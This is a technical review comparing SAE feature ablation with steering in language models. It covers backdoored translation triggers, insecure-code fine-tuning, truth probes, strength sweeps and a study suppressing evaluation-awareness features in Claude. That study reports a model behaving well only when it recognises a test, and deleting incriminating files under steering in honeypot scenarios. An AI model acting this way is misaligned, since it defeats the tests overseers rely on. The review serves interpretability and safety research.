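Ablating a single feature often produced most of the effect. In the larger model, the best single ablation accounted for 67 of the 79 points for French and 90 of the 92 for German. Both results come from very sparse SAEs trained to use about one feature per token. Such an SAE can't easily split a concept among several active features, which may be why ablating one had such a large effect.

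Antoun and colleagues call a feature a "causal handle" if ablating it suppresses the switch or steering with it induces one. Either result is evidence of causal influence, and someone who wants to disable a backdoor only needs the ablation to work. But the label doesn't distinguish features that are sufficient but not necessary from features that are necessary but not sufficient.

Many features in the study had little effect when steered or ablated. In layer 15 of the larger model, features from the attention and MLP outputs detected the triggers perfectly, but steering with them produced the target language on at most 2% of prompts, and ablating them lowered the switching rate by at most 4 percentage points.

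### A habit that neither edit changed

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, found no effect from either steering or ablating features. Enkhbayar tested whether a model learns to write insecure code from examples that warn against it. Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 wrote insecure code on 16.7% of test prompts. This rose to 83.3% after fine-tuning on insecure code presented as correct. Warnings such as "DO NOT USE" made little difference, as the rate still rose to 76.7% when the same kind of code carried them.

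Enkhbayar ran the SAE experiments on layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Setting four features associated with insecure code to zero during generation left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Amplifying them by factors of 2 and 5 had no significant effect either. Fine-tuning the model with the features held at zero reduced the rate to 0% and modestly lowered the model's score on a general coding test.

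If the factors multiply each feature's current activation, doubling changes it by as much as ablation does, and a factor of 5 changes it by four times as much. This makes the comparison unusually fair in terms of edit size, but a rate of 88% can rise by only 12 points, so amplification has much less room than ablation to change the outcome. A better test of whether the features are sufficient would amplify them in a model that rarely writes insecure code.

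Enkhbayar concludes that the habit of writing insecure code is spread over many features and that redundant circuits compensate when some are ablated. The experiments do not test this, since they neither ablate larger groups nor measure how later layers respond. A simpler explanation is that these four features have little influence on whether the model writes insecure code, which would also explain why amplifying them did nothing. The four came from a set of 11 that had passed a statistical filter for false discoveries. The ablation left the other seven in place, including number 8684, which Enkhbayar considers the most important.

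The result of clamping during training is also hard to interpret. If the clamp had only stopped the model from learning the habit, we would expect a rate near the original 16.7%, not zero. Even a model fine-tuned on extra secure code wrote insecure code on 10% of prompts. But the figures may not be comparable, because the 88% rate probably comes from another test. The rates in the main experiment are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 test prompts, and 88% is not such a multiple. In any case, fine-tuning with a clamp changes the model's weights, so its success does not show that the features were necessary in the model that had already learned the habit.

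### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network learned to represent only 22 of the 32. Bal trained SAEs on the 8-dimensional activations and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction.

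To test ablation, Bal presented one true feature alone and set its matching SAE feature to zero. To test steering, Bal left the true feature out and forced the SAE feature to a fixed value. Both tests used the same score,

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{change in the intended output}}{\text{average change in the other outputs}}.$$

A score near 1 means the edit affected its target no more than anything else. The table compares a well-trained SAE with a deliberately poor one that used too many features at once.

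| Result | Well-trained SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| True features with a close match | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Close matches that were never active | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity of ablation | 134 | 68 |
| Median specificity of steering | 38 | 17 |

For a typical feature, both edits affected what they were meant to affect. Ablation scored higher on specificity, but specificity is a ratio, so the higher score does not mean that ablation had the larger effect.

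The five features that were never active had an ablation effect of exactly zero and steering specificities between 143 and 310. This is the asymmetry in its most extreme form, and here the cause is known. To save space, the toy network had stored some pairs of true features in opposite directions, $d$ and $-d$. The matching SAE feature has direction $d$, and its encoder gives a positive activation when the first true feature is present. For the second, the encoder's output is negative, and ReLU turns it into zero. Ablating the SAE feature then removes nothing. Forcing its activation to $-c$ instead gives

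$$x' = x - c\,d,$$

which adds the second true feature. In this case, steering means negative clamping.

The matching method contributes to this result. Bal ignored the sign when searching for the closest direction, so an SAE feature pointing in exactly the opposite direction counted as a perfect match. The well-trained SAE still has to reconstruct the second true feature, so other SAE features presumably represent it. If Bal had required the sign to match, the search might have found one that was active and could be ablated.

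A sign error in Bal's first steering code had hidden the effect. The code always pushed the matched feature upwards. In a test case where the match pointed the wrong way, this pushed the output below zero, the network's final ReLU set it to zero, and the measured effect was 0.0. With the correct sign, the effect was positive. Without the correction, the five features would have appeared to respond to neither steering nor ablation. A steering result of zero can therefore mean that the researchers pushed the feature in the wrong direction.

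Bal's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features are causally inert, comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE, in which 17 of 22 matched features were never active. It needs some care because it counts all matches, and only about 11% of matches for that kind of SAE passed the threshold for a close match. In the later run shown in the table, 3 of 18 close matches were inactive.

Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, but only seven passed, even with a looser threshold for matches. Their median specificity was 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, with wide, overlapping uncertainty ranges. Seven features are too few to tell whether the two edits differ in a real model, but both were much less precise than in the toy network.

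### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic has used SAE features to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the test gives false reassurance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes experiments that suppressed this recognition to see whether the model's behaviour worsened.

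The researchers chose ten SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on safety tests during training. They also made four vectors by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt, such as a "real scenario" from a "fictional scenario".

The researchers suppressed each direction by steering against it at every token, with the same strength whether or not the feature was active. This was negative steering, not ablation. They set the strength for SAE features to a fixed multiple of the activation's average length, and adjusted it by trial and error to get visible effects without garbled text.

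| Test | Responses that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The honeypots are invented situations that give the model a chance to act unethically, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Every direction made Sonnet 4.5 mention a test less often on these prompts. Most either raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1% and 5% or did not raise it. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions about 11% of the time without steering.

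As a control, Anthropic steered against ten random SAE features, using vectors of the same length. This reduced mentions of a test less and produced no misaligned actions, so the strength of the steering alone probably doesn't explain the original effect. The control is a fair match for the ten chosen features but not for the four contrast vectors, whose lengths varied.

It is unclear why behaviour changed. In one example, steering led the model to delete incriminating files without any of its usual reasoning about whether it should. The researchers suggest that the model may have stopped considering the ethics of its actions, or that steering may have weakened its reasoning in general. They also can't rule out that some of the directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour.

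Negative steering does not establish whether the model needs these features at their natural levels, but the system card provides some indirect evidence. In a sample of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, four of the features only weakly predicted which of the responses that did not mention a test were misaligned. This suggests that normal variation in the features accounts for little of the variation in behaviour, so setting them to zero might also have had a small effect.

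The researchers also suppressed the same directions during longer automated audits, at a lower strength to keep the model coherent. Suppressing either of two directions, one of them the "Fake or suspicious content" feature, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 extends this kind of experiment to deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology.

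### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

There are four main explanations for why clamping a feature often changes a model more than ablating it. They could all be true, and different ones may apply to different features, so testing each one requires a prediction that does not follow from the others.

The first possible explanation is how researchers select features. They often choose features that respond to a concept or steer well, but a feature can do either without the model relying on it. If selection is the cause, features chosen for their ablation effect on one set of prompts should also matter when ablated on new prompts, even if they are no more active than the features chosen before. If something else is the cause, ablating single features should still have little effect, however researchers choose them.

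Even for well-chosen features, clamping could have a larger effect than ablation simply because it usually moves the activation much further. If so, raising and lowering a feature by the same amount on the same tokens should change the output about equally, in opposite directions. Under the other explanations, lowering the feature should still change the output less.

If the SAE splits information across features, ablating one leaves the information in the others. Ablating several features that carry the same content on the same prompt should then have a much larger effect than ablating equally active but unrelated features, provided both edits move the activation the same distance. The GPT-2 experiment on names did not test this, because its features belonged to different names. The effect of the joint ablation should also remain when researchers prevent later layers from responding to it.

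Compensation occurs when later layers partly restore what an ablation removed. Researchers can test for it by holding those layers' outputs at their pre-ablation values. If the layers had been compensating, a single ablation should then have a larger effect on the model's output, which none of the other explanations predicts.

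## Experiments on how features are selected

Researchers usually find a feature by looking for one that is active on text about a concept. The effect of ablating it depends on both how active it is and how strongly the output responds to it. The attribution formula from the Sonnet study, $a_i = f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i)$, multiplies the feature's activation by the change in the output for each unit added along its direction. Choosing a feature by its concept makes its activation large on relevant text, but the output may still respond weakly to it. The effect of steering by addition depends only on the change in the output per unit added. In this invented example, the output responds in proportion to each edit.

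| Feature | Activation | Effect per unit | Drop when ablated | Rise when 20 is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, little influence | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Inactive, strong influence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Active, strong influence | 4 | 1 | 4 | 20 |

The first feature is a bad choice for both clamping and ablation, so choosing features by concept doesn't by itself explain why clamping has a larger effect. It could explain the difference if researchers ablate good steering features on prompts where those features are inactive, or if we compare clamping demonstrations that use carefully chosen features with ablations of features like the first.

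### Input and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures what a feature responds to separately from what it promotes. They start with the logit lens, which converts an internal vector directly into token scores, as the model does with its final vector. They apply it to a feature's decoder direction to get the tokens that the feature would promote if no later layer intervened. They keep the top 20 of these tokens, called $L$ here.

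For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and find the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens,

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } T \text{ that are also in } L}{\text{number of tokens in } T}.$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest activation that any feature has there. They then look at the most likely token in $L$, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and compute

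$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

The vocabulary is so large that the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any likely token. The output score is therefore roughly how much steering raises the probability of the feature's best token.

Two features from the smaller Gemma 2 model show the difference. The first, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. With strong steering, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second, in layer 22, promotes words for hair and has an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue a story with a girl whose hair was a mess.

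Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Features in between usually scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and these tended to steer less cleanly. For example, steering with a feature for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

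A model may still use a feature that has a low output score. The score counts only the tokens in $L$, so it leaves out the effect of the "primary" feature on the word "school". If the model uses that feature to predict "school" after "primary", ablating it there could have a large effect. The features whose joint removal ruined in-context labelling came from layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2 model, near the depth where both scores are usually low.

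### Steering after filtering by output score

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how often tokens from $L$ appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average was 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Keeping random groups of the same size did not change the average significantly. Filtering by output score also helped among late-layer features alone, so the score does more than pick out the right layers.

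This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from $L$. AxBench is a more independent test because a language model judges the text. The table gives the average scores, out of 2, for the larger model.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

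Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered scores with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's, perhaps because they sampled different instructions. Filtering improved steering by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 relative to those unfiltered scores. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature failed the threshold, whereas the published scores of competing methods cover all the concepts.

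Filtering by output score selects features for what they do when forced on. The score doesn't require a feature to be active on the prompts where someone later ablates it. If the hair feature is at zero on a prompt, ablating it removes nothing, however well it steers. Its input score is zero, so the tokens that activate it most strongly are not the hair words it promotes. A researcher who ablated it only on hair words might find little or nothing to remove, even if the model had used it one token earlier to predict them.

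The steering strength also does not depend on the feature's own activation range. A feature whose activation never exceeds 2 is steered at the same strength as one that reaches 50. The weaker feature could therefore get a high output score at a value far above its maximum, while ablating it would be a small edit even on the text that activates it most.

### Features behind a truth probe

The output score measures steering, so it doesn't show whether better selection would make ablations stronger. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this with features related to truth. They gave the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They also applied an existing linear probe that uses layer 20 activations to detect whether a statement is true. On the deceptive prompts,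 the probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98).

They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways. The first ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's weight vector $w$. The second used the average size of the gradient of the model's logit difference between "True" and "False" with respect to the feature's activation. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though that is more than the two or three expected by chance.

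Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features at the last token of the prompt, leaving the reconstruction error in place. Ablating 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and random features about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations did not simply break it.

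The shared features had a smaller advantage in some checks. Across five resamples of the data, ablating them changed 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for the probe-only features. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

A further comparison used 16 features from each of five sources.

| How the features were chosen | Answers changed |
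|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's output, including activation | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

Ablating the shared features changed twice as many answers as ablating the features closest to the probe, even though it removed less of the activation's length (an average of 5.7%, compared with 13.9%). The size of the edit therefore does not explain why the shared features mattered more.

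The weak result for the features with the largest gradients is the most relevant to steering. A large gradient means that a small change in the feature would have a large effect on the answer, but the feature may still be inactive. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that some of these features may be close to zero in practice, which would make them like the second feature in the invented example. The best group came from a method that took activation into account, which fits this explanation. Steering with the same 16 features would test it.

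It is less clear whether the shared features carry information about truth. In a sample of 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710. Ablating 16 shared features changed 86 (12%) of those answers to "False", but only 4 (4%) of the 90 "False" answers to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features may partly carry a general preference for answering "True", which the ablation weakened.

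Ablating even the best choice of 16 features left more than 80% of the answers unchanged. Projecting out the probe's entire direction changed only 18.1% of them, so a few features related to this probe were perhaps never likely to have a larger effect. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one task, but it shows that the selection method alone can double or triple the effect of an ablation.

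### What discovery scores leave undetermined

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows mathematically that these scores can fail to determine how a network responds to an intervention. Scores such as correlations and probe coefficients depend on how activations and outputs vary together across natural prompts. An intervention can move the activation in a direction in which it never varies across those prompts. Two networks could then agree on every observed prompt but respond differently to the intervention, and no score computed from the observations could distinguish them.

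To find out how far such a score can mislead, they compare two predictions of an intervention's effect. Let $H$ stand for the activations at every token position after the first, $F(H)$ for the output and $\Delta(H)$ for the edit. The first prediction is the attribution,

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big],$$

which multiplies the edit by the model's sensitivity on each prompt and averages the results. The second comes from a linear probe. It fits a straight line that predicts the output from the last token's position along the feature's direction, then multiplies the slope by the average change that the edit makes to that position. This gives the probe's prediction, $\rho(\Delta)$.

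Their main result is an exact formula for the gap between the two:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e.$$

In words, the probe's prediction differs from the attribution for three reasons:

- The Stein residual $s$ arises when the slope of the line across prompts differs from the model's average local sensitivity, as it can when the response is curved.
- The omitted-variable term $c$ arises when the feature varies together with something else that affects the output. Suppose two numbers are always equal and the output copies the second. A probe on the first predicts that changing it will change the output, but changing it alone does nothing.
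- The edit-gradient covariance $e$ arises when an edit is larger on the prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. It is zero for a fixed push but not necessarily for an ablation, which removes more where the feature is more active.

The attribution is still only a linear estimate. In one of Guo and colleagues' toy examples, an activation $x$ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the output is $x^2/4$. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 in half the cases and leaves it at 0 in the others, so the true average change is −0.5. The attribution is −1, while the probe's prediction happens to be correct at −0.5.

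In real models, the attribution did much better. Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, both Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer became more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe scored so low partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

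### When the probe and the ablation concern different tokens

Many of those predictions of no change occur because the probe uses only the activation at the last token. Suppose that in the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a feature is active on "Turkey" but not on "speak". Ablating it changes the vector at "Turkey", and attention in later layers can carry that change to the last token and affect the answer. But the ablation doesn't change the activation that the probe uses at "speak", so the probe predicts exactly zero change, however large the real effect is. In the formula, $\rho$ and $s$ are both zero, which leaves $\alpha = e - c$.

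Guo and colleagues counted how often the probe predicted no change, or almost none, for an ablation with non-negligible attribution. They had selected the features with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each feature helps predict the output while accounting for correlations between features. Each case in the table is one feature on one task.

| Model | Cases | Probe misses the effect | Attribution itself negligible |
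|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 230 | 30% | 24% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 457 | 29% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 23 | 4% | 9% |

In 213 of the 217 cases that the probe missed, the feature was never active at the last token. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing their main results, and the Llama figure is based on only 23 cases.

In each of these misses, the probe predicts no effect where the gradient predicts one. The misses could therefore lead a researcher to pass over features worth ablating, but they do not explain why an ablation would be weak. The last column is more relevant to that question, because it counts the cases in which a feature had passed a statistical test for its association with the output, but the gradient predicted that ablating it would do almost nothing. There were 208 of these among the 756 cases (28%).

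On the Turkey prompt, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the top-ranked of 39 selected features raised this to 35.3%, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%, even though that edit was a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the point, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

### Choosing features for their ablation effect

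Guo and colleagues also tested whether features chosen for their effect on some prompts also have an effect on new ones. They used four fifths of the prompts to choose groups of up to ten features, then ablated each group on the remaining prompts. The table gives the average size of the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for each task. The figures for correlation and FDFI follow from the differences the paper reports.

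| Model | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by correlation | Chosen by FDFI | Chosen by probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.17 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.10 | under 0.01 |

Choosing features by attribution produced effects about 2.5 to 16 times as large as choosing them by correlation. Attribution did better in all 28 combinations of model and task, and it still did better in every model after the researchers divided each effect by the size of the edit. Its advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear.

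The comparison somewhat favours attribution, because that method picks the group of features with the largest total predicted effect and so avoids combining features that push the answer in opposite directions. Features chosen by correlation may partly cancel each other out. The test also used groups, so it is weaker evidence about ablating a single well-chosen feature.

A good feature to ablate is not necessarily a good one to steer strongly. Guo and colleagues checked how often the feature with the largest attribution also had the largest steering effect among the selected candidates. It did in all 28 combinations for a small push, in 18 for a push equal to the feature's maximum activation, and in 10 for a push five times that size. Random choice would succeed in about three. Selecting features by the effect of a strong clamp will therefore often give different features than selecting them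 by attribution.

### How much selection can explain

How features were selected could explain much of the evidence from features that researchers chose only for their activity, such as most of the translation features in Gemma 2. It is also a plausible explanation for why the insecure-code features had no clear effect under either edit.

It is harder to tell how much selection contributed to the weak effect of the GPT-2 name features. Features chosen by attribution might have had a stronger effect, but Munigety did not make that comparison.

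Activity and influence may also coincide more often than the input and output scores suggest. In the reply to AxBench, features chosen for their correlation with forum tags steered nearly as well without the output-score filter as with it.

Poor feature selection cannot explain why ablation has little effect when the ablated features are active on the tested prompt and also steer well. In one layer of the smaller backdoored model, researchers chose features that were active at the end of the French trigger. Steering with a single feature almost always produced French, yet zeroing the chosen features together barely weakened the trigger. If the features had little influence on the language, steering should have failed too.

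The question about bats is an even clearer case, because the feature was active on the edited tokens and only the value it was set to changed. Ablating a different feature might have had a stronger effect, but the choice of feature cannot explain why clamping this one to a negative value reversed the answer when ablating it did not.

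## Sweeps of intervention strength and random-direction controls

The bat question suggests that the size of the edit matters. Researchers have examined this by increasing the edit's strength step by step and comparing feature directions with random directions at the same strength.

### How outputs respond to small and large pushes

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, added vectors of increasing length to GPT-2 small's residual stream at the input to layer 6, at every position in about 2 million tokens of web text. They used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. The longest vectors had a length of 101, while two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. When the vectors pointed from an activation towards its SAE reconstruction, the predictions typically changed very little at first, and then roughly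 in proportion to the extra length. Researchers call the initial range, where predictions barely change, an activation plateau.

Some of this shape comes from the measure. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so doubling a small push quadruples the divergence even if the logits respond linearly. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, also found plateaus when they measured the ordinary distance between the original and altered vectors near the end of the network, which doesn't have this property. They kept the length of the edited vector fixed by rotating it:

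$$x' = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\; \|x\|\, u,$$

where $u$ is a vector of length one at right angles to $x$. The later growth in the effect therefore can't come from making the vector longer.

A plateau makes a small edit less effective than its length suggests. Suppose the output doesn't change over the first 10 units of an edit, then changes by 1 for each further unit. An ablation that moves the vector by 4 has no effect, while a clamp that moves it by 100 changes the output by 90. Raising the feature by 4 would have no effect either, so the difference between the ablation and the clamp would come entirely from their size.

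The direction of the push also matters. Lee and Heimersheim found that pushing GPT-2's activations along SAE features changed its predictions more than pushing them equally far in uniformly random directions. The features were inactive in the text, so this was steering from zero. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and random directions with similar variation are a harder baseline. Only some SAEs' features had larger effects than this baseline, and sparser SAEs did better. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2 is also more sensitive to pushes towards artificial activations built from SAE features than towards random ones. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports greater sensitivity to very small pushes along differences between real activations than along random directions, from layer 3 onwards.

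Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for a subtler sign that a model treats feature directions specially. They pushed the activation along two directions at once and modelled the response as depending on

$$w_1 |v_1|^p + w_2 |v_2|^p,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the distances along the two directions and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the model's sensitivities to them. If $p$ is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, only the total length matters, so splitting a push between the directions makes no difference. If $p$ is greater than 2, a split push has less effect than a push of the same length along one of them.

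Directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", had a measured $p$ of about 2.3 across six models. SAE features, tested in one early layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, gave a smaller value that was still above 2, while random directions gave about 2. If the model is equally sensitive to two feature directions, a push split evenly between them has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as long as a push along one of them to have the same effect, which is only about 5% longer at $p = 2.3$. The model does seem to respond more strongly to some directions, but in this test the advantage is tiny compared with the differences in length between a typical clamp and a typical ablation.

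### A strength sweep for an Eiffel Tower feature

A public attempt to recreate the Golden Gate demonstration with an open model shows that generated text can change sharply with intervention strength. The experimenters used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a layer-15 feature for the Eiffel Tower. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77, and activation vectors at that layer typically have a length of about 15.

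At a strength of 8, Llama answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. Across 50 prompts, the model ignored the tower at low strengths, then began to mention it fairly abruptly as its fluency fell. At higher strengths it wrote strings such as "E E E E E" and no longer mentioned the tower.

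The best strength was about half the typical length of the activation, or roughly twice the feature's maximum. Even at that strength, AxBench's three ratings averaged only 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency on 400 prompts. The combined score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a system prompt that told the model to mention the tower.

The experimenters did not ablate the feature, but their sweep still helps in judging ablation. Ablation could move the vector by at most about 4.77, the same distance as raising the feature from zero to its natural maximum. That is well below the strength at which the model began to mention the tower reliably. So if ablation had little visible effect, steering within the feature's natural range would do no better on most of these prompts.

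Multiples of a feature's maximum are a poor scale for comparing models. Templeton and colleagues often clamped Sonnet's features to 5 to 10 times their maximum. Those multiples would mean strengths of about 24 to 48 here, but anything above 20 almost always made Llama write gibberish. For the same reason, the usable range that Durmus et al. found for Sonnet may not carry over to other models. Intervention size, measured relative to the activation's normal length, is easier to compare.

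Clamping made the concept appear in the text more often than adding the direction at the same strength, without further loss of quality, which is the opposite of the AxBench result. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers together, with strengths set by an automated search, raised the combined score only marginally, and the concept rating fell slightly. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed better settings because its scores were very noisy.

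### A feature whose effect changes in kind

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) argues that researchers usually test a feature's label at only one intervention strength. It proposes a grid with different strengths as columns and three conditions as rows: one feature, several features together, and random directions that distort the activation equally.

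One study examined the narrow vocabulary that small chat models use when asked open questions about themselves, such as what fascinates them. Qwen3 1.7B tends to answer with words like "consciousness" and "existence". To find features related to this habit, the researchers compared activations on such answers with those on recipes and practical instructions. They then added feature directions, scaled to length one, at every token.

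One Qwen feature seemed to represent the disclaimer that the speaker is only an AI. The researchers steered it on eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 responses to each. They also measured vocabulary variety, the number of different words in a response divided by its total number of words.

| Strength | Responses with a disclaimer | Vocabulary variety (unsteered = 1) |
|---|---|---|
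| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0.16 |

At +500, Qwen often replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, as in "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". If the label were complete, raising the feature should have preserved or increased the disclaimers. At +1,000, Qwen mostly repeated itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes what the feature does at its usual level, and that the same direction has another effect at higher levels.

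Steering does change the voice of the responses, but it also degrades the text. At +500, only 12 of the 96 responses were free of repeated phrases and had a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for broken text, which looks for very short outputs and immediate repetition, flagged none of the +500 responses. Earlier steering results that rely on such checks could include much damaged text.

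A similar feature in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave a cleaner result, changing the voice of the responses with no sign that the text had broken down. At −200, the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share using a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Vocabulary variety stayed at 0.98 of its normal level.

It is unclear how common such changes are. Another Qwen feature only produced more philosophical vocabulary as the researchers raised it, and a third seemed to reverse its effect only because the output had started repeating the same words. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no other coherent change of voice, but it had little chance of finding one because Qwen's text was usually repetitive by the time the strength could change its voice.

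These edits are far larger than an ablation. Qwen's activations have an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts and 840 on the generated text. The top-ranked feature for philosophical vocabulary averaged only about 12 higher in philosophical answers than in practical ones. If its decoder direction has length one, a push of 500 is about 40 times that difference. The negative strengths take the feature far below zero, so none of the results shows what ablating it would do.

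The direction with the larger effect also differs between the two models. In Qwen, a push of +500 reduced disclaimers by 53 percentage points, while −500 reduced them by only 15. In Gemma, −100 reduced them by 19 points and made most responses use "we", while +100 left the disclaimer rate unchanged. Gemma was already giving disclaimers almost every time, so raising the feature had little room to increase them. Even with edits of equal length, the comparison therefore depends on how common the behaviour already is.

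### Suppressing three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left Qwen's recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three together at that strength, Qwen kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". Its explanation of a car engine repeated the phrase "high-pressure".

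The joint edit is larger, because the three directions add up. The squared length of their sum is three, plus twice the cosine between each pair:

$$\|d_1 + d_2 + d_3\|^2 = 3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110) \approx 3.66.$$

The sum therefore has a length of about 1.91, so a joint coefficient of −500 moves the activation by about 956, while a single feature at −500 moves it by 500. Comparing the two would confuse the effect of combining features with the effect of pushing almost twice as far. A single feature at −1,000 is the fairer comparison. On the prompts, that edit and the joint edit both leave the vector about one and a half times its original length and about 50 degrees from its original direction.

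One further control used 50 random directions at −1,000, which distort the vector about as much. Another used five groups of three unrelated features that are active on practical tasks. A detector then searched for placeholder codes in the answers to three introspective and three practical prompts.

| Edit | Length of the push | Completions with placeholder codes | Vocabulary variety |
|---|---|---|---|
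| Three related features at −500 | 956 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature at −1,000 | 1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.65 |
| Random directions at −1,000 | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.65 |
| Unrelated groups of three at −500 | 943–964 | 0 of 360 | 0.30–1.17 |

Pushing Qwen along random directions reduced its vocabulary variety by about a third, as much as suppressing the philosophy feature did. But Qwen usually stayed on task, and in a smaller run most of its recipes still contained olive oil or tomato. The detector flagged six random-direction completions, three of them only for ordinary abbreviations or explanations in brackets. The placeholder codes therefore depend on the direction of the push, although a push of this length does general damage in almost any direction.

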